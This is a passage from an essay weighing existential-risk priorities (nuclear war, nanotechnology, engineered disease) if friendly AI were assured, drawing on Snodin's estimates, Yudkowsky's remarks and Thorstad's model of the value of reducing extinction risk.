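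- **Nuclear risk.** The US government spends over $2 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and materials. Independent groups have much less. The MacArthur Foundation gave them $231 million between 2014 and 2020, in some years more than half of all foundation money in the field, and decided in 2021 to stop.
- **Nanotechnology.** Snodin estimated in 2022 that people concerned with the long-term future had together put in the equivalent of half a full-time worker at most, over the previous five years, on how to prepare for it. He thought the Foresight Institute might add about as much again. By his estimate, $10 million to $100 million a year was going into building the technology.

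Judged on neglect alone, nanotechnology would be the clear priority. Suppose it carries a 1% risk of extinction, the equivalent of half a person is working on that risk, and each doubling of the workforce on any risk reduces it by 2%. Raising the workforce to four would then reduce the risk by about 0.06 percentage points. If engineered disease carries a 3.3% risk and 5,000 people work on it, adding another 5,000 would reduce the risk by 0.066 points. On average, each person added to work on nanotechnology would reduce the risk of extinction over a thousand times as much as each person added to work on engineered disease.

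It is a mistake to assume that each doubling removes 2% of the danger for both disease and nanotechnology. People working on disease can improve a vaccine or screen orders for dangerous DNA, while those preparing for nanotechnology have to plan for machines that may be impossible and that nobody can yet describe in detail. If each doubling removed a thousandth as much of the danger from nanotechnology, most of its advantage would disappear.

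Snodin nevertheless saw value in working out what people would do if they knew advanced nanotechnology would arrive in 2032, forecasting its main effects, and monitoring the most relevant laboratories for signs of surprising progress. He wanted two or three people to be spending at least half their time on such work within three years, and the equivalent of about four people to be working on it full-time within five. He also warned that the work could backfire by making the technology sound exciting, especially to armed forces, and so causing it to arrive sooner.

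Snodin would have ranked nanotechnology slightly below AI safety, AI governance and biological risks for a researcher equally suited to all four. If friendly AI were assured, there would be much less reason to work on AI safety and governance, but biological risks would still rank above nanotechnology. Snodin also suspected that preparing for nanotechnology would be much less useful if transformative AI came first, because the world would then be too hard to predict. This doubt applies directly to the case where friendly AI arrives soon but doesn't protect against other catastrophes, in which the danger from nanotechnology is greatest and planning for it is hardest.

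The few nanotechnology positions could reasonably go to people who suit them, while most others could work on disease and nuclear risk. A donor who wants to act quickly may do better to fund independent nuclear groups, because they have lost their largest funder and could probably rehire people who already know the subject.

### Whether specialists could switch

Many AI safety workers should continue that work unless every powerful AI is assured to be friendly. Even if researchers had found a reliable way to make AI friendly, someone would still have to check that companies used it.

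Some of those free to leave would find it easier than others. People who work on AI policy already think about inspections, treaties and rivalry between states, and could apply much of this to nuclear weapons or nanofactories. Snodin thought experience of planning in other fields would be useful for nanotechnology, as would a doctorate in chemistry, physics, biology or materials science. Engineers who protect AI models from theft could protect laboratories that hold dangerous germs. Mathematicians who study the goals of superintelligent machines would have fewer transferable skills.

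Retraining also takes time. If friendly AI will arrive in ten years and end the other dangers, someone who spends five years becoming a virologist will have only five years to use the training. If friendly AI is a century away, the five years spent retraining hardly matter.

A specialist who can't usefully switch fields can still fund someone else's work. In recorded answers from January 2010, Yudkowsky advised people to do what they were best at and donate the money, and gave investment banking as an example. He had donations to his own institute in mind, but the reasoning works for any cause. A machine-learning engineer with a high salary at an AI company might do more against disease by funding two biologists than by retraining as a mediocre biologist.

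In the same recordings, someone asked Yudkowsky what he would do if an all-knowing being told him that he was wrong and the economist Robin Hanson was right about the future of AI. Yudkowsky changed the question to what he would do if he learned that friendly AI was important, but that he could contribute nothing to it and his work so far had been worse than useless. He said he would publish a retraction and then mostly promote human rationality. If he could not do that either, he would probably become a computer programmer and write science fiction as a hobby. He added that such a large mistake would make him doubt his ability to teach rationality.

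Yudkowsky's answer mainly reflects what he thought he was good at. It doesn't show what he would do if friendly AI were assured, because in the situation he imagined, unfriendly AI might still kill everyone, and other people would still need to think clearly enough to prevent it. Shulman reported a different choice, that Yudkowsky would work on nanotechnology if he knew AI was impossible. That doesn't show his view of the assured case either, because there would be no friendly AI to protect anybody.

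### Whether the remaining dangers deserve priority at all

Even if nuclear war or disease ranks next among the existential risks, someone might do more good by reducing poverty. Thorstad (2023) argued in *High risk, low reward* that if the danger will continue, preventing extinction is much less valuable than many people think.

He began with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*, and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century. If people survive this century, they can expect 1/*r* centuries in all, including this one, so survival is worth *v*/*r*. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* lowers it by *fr*. Its value is therefore

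*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives people more to prevent now, but it also means that they will probably die out soon afterwards, and the two effects cancel out. No action that affects only this century can be worth more than one extra century, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, because those who survive the dangerous period can expect a very long future. The figure falls to 2.8 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 1.6 if it lasts two but the later risk is 1% a century. Thorstad compares a person with a 20% daily chance of dying over a weekend to someone who faces the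 same chance every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubted that humanity would become safe enough. He thought current trends toward greater wisdom were far too weak, though some writers hope that people will grow wiser. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies would choose to spend more on safety. Thorstad replied that new technology causes more of the danger than consumption does, and that safety research, such as work on asteroid deflection, can itself be dangerous.

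Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agreed that reducing risks one by one would not be enough, and suspected that humanity needs "a real game-changer". Settlements in space might help against war and disease.

Thorstad mentioned in a footnote that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single power able to manage the risks, but he left the question aside as too large for his paper. If a friendly AI that would protect civilisation in this way is assured, his main objection to the astronomical importance of reducing today's risks is much weaker.

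Suppose, based on Ord's figures, that dangers other than AI carry a 7% risk this century. If a friendly AI then holds the risk at 0.1% a century, surviving this century gives humanity an expected future of 1,000 centuries. Cutting the 7% by a tenth raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points, which adds seven expected centuries. If the AI does not protect people and the risk stays at 7% a century, the same work adds only a tenth of a century.

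This 70-fold difference depends on the AI remaining friendly and in control for 1,000 centuries, or 100,000 years. If it let the risk rise to 1% a century, the seven centuries would fall to 0.7. A singleton that gradually became a tyrant could also make the value of later centuries much less than *v*, or even negative.

Without a protective AI, preventing extinction would still be worth a lot to the people who would otherwise die. In a world of eight billion, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.7 percentage points would save 56 million lives on average. Under Thorstad's argument, preventing nuclear war and disease would then compete with reducing poverty on how many people a given sum can help.
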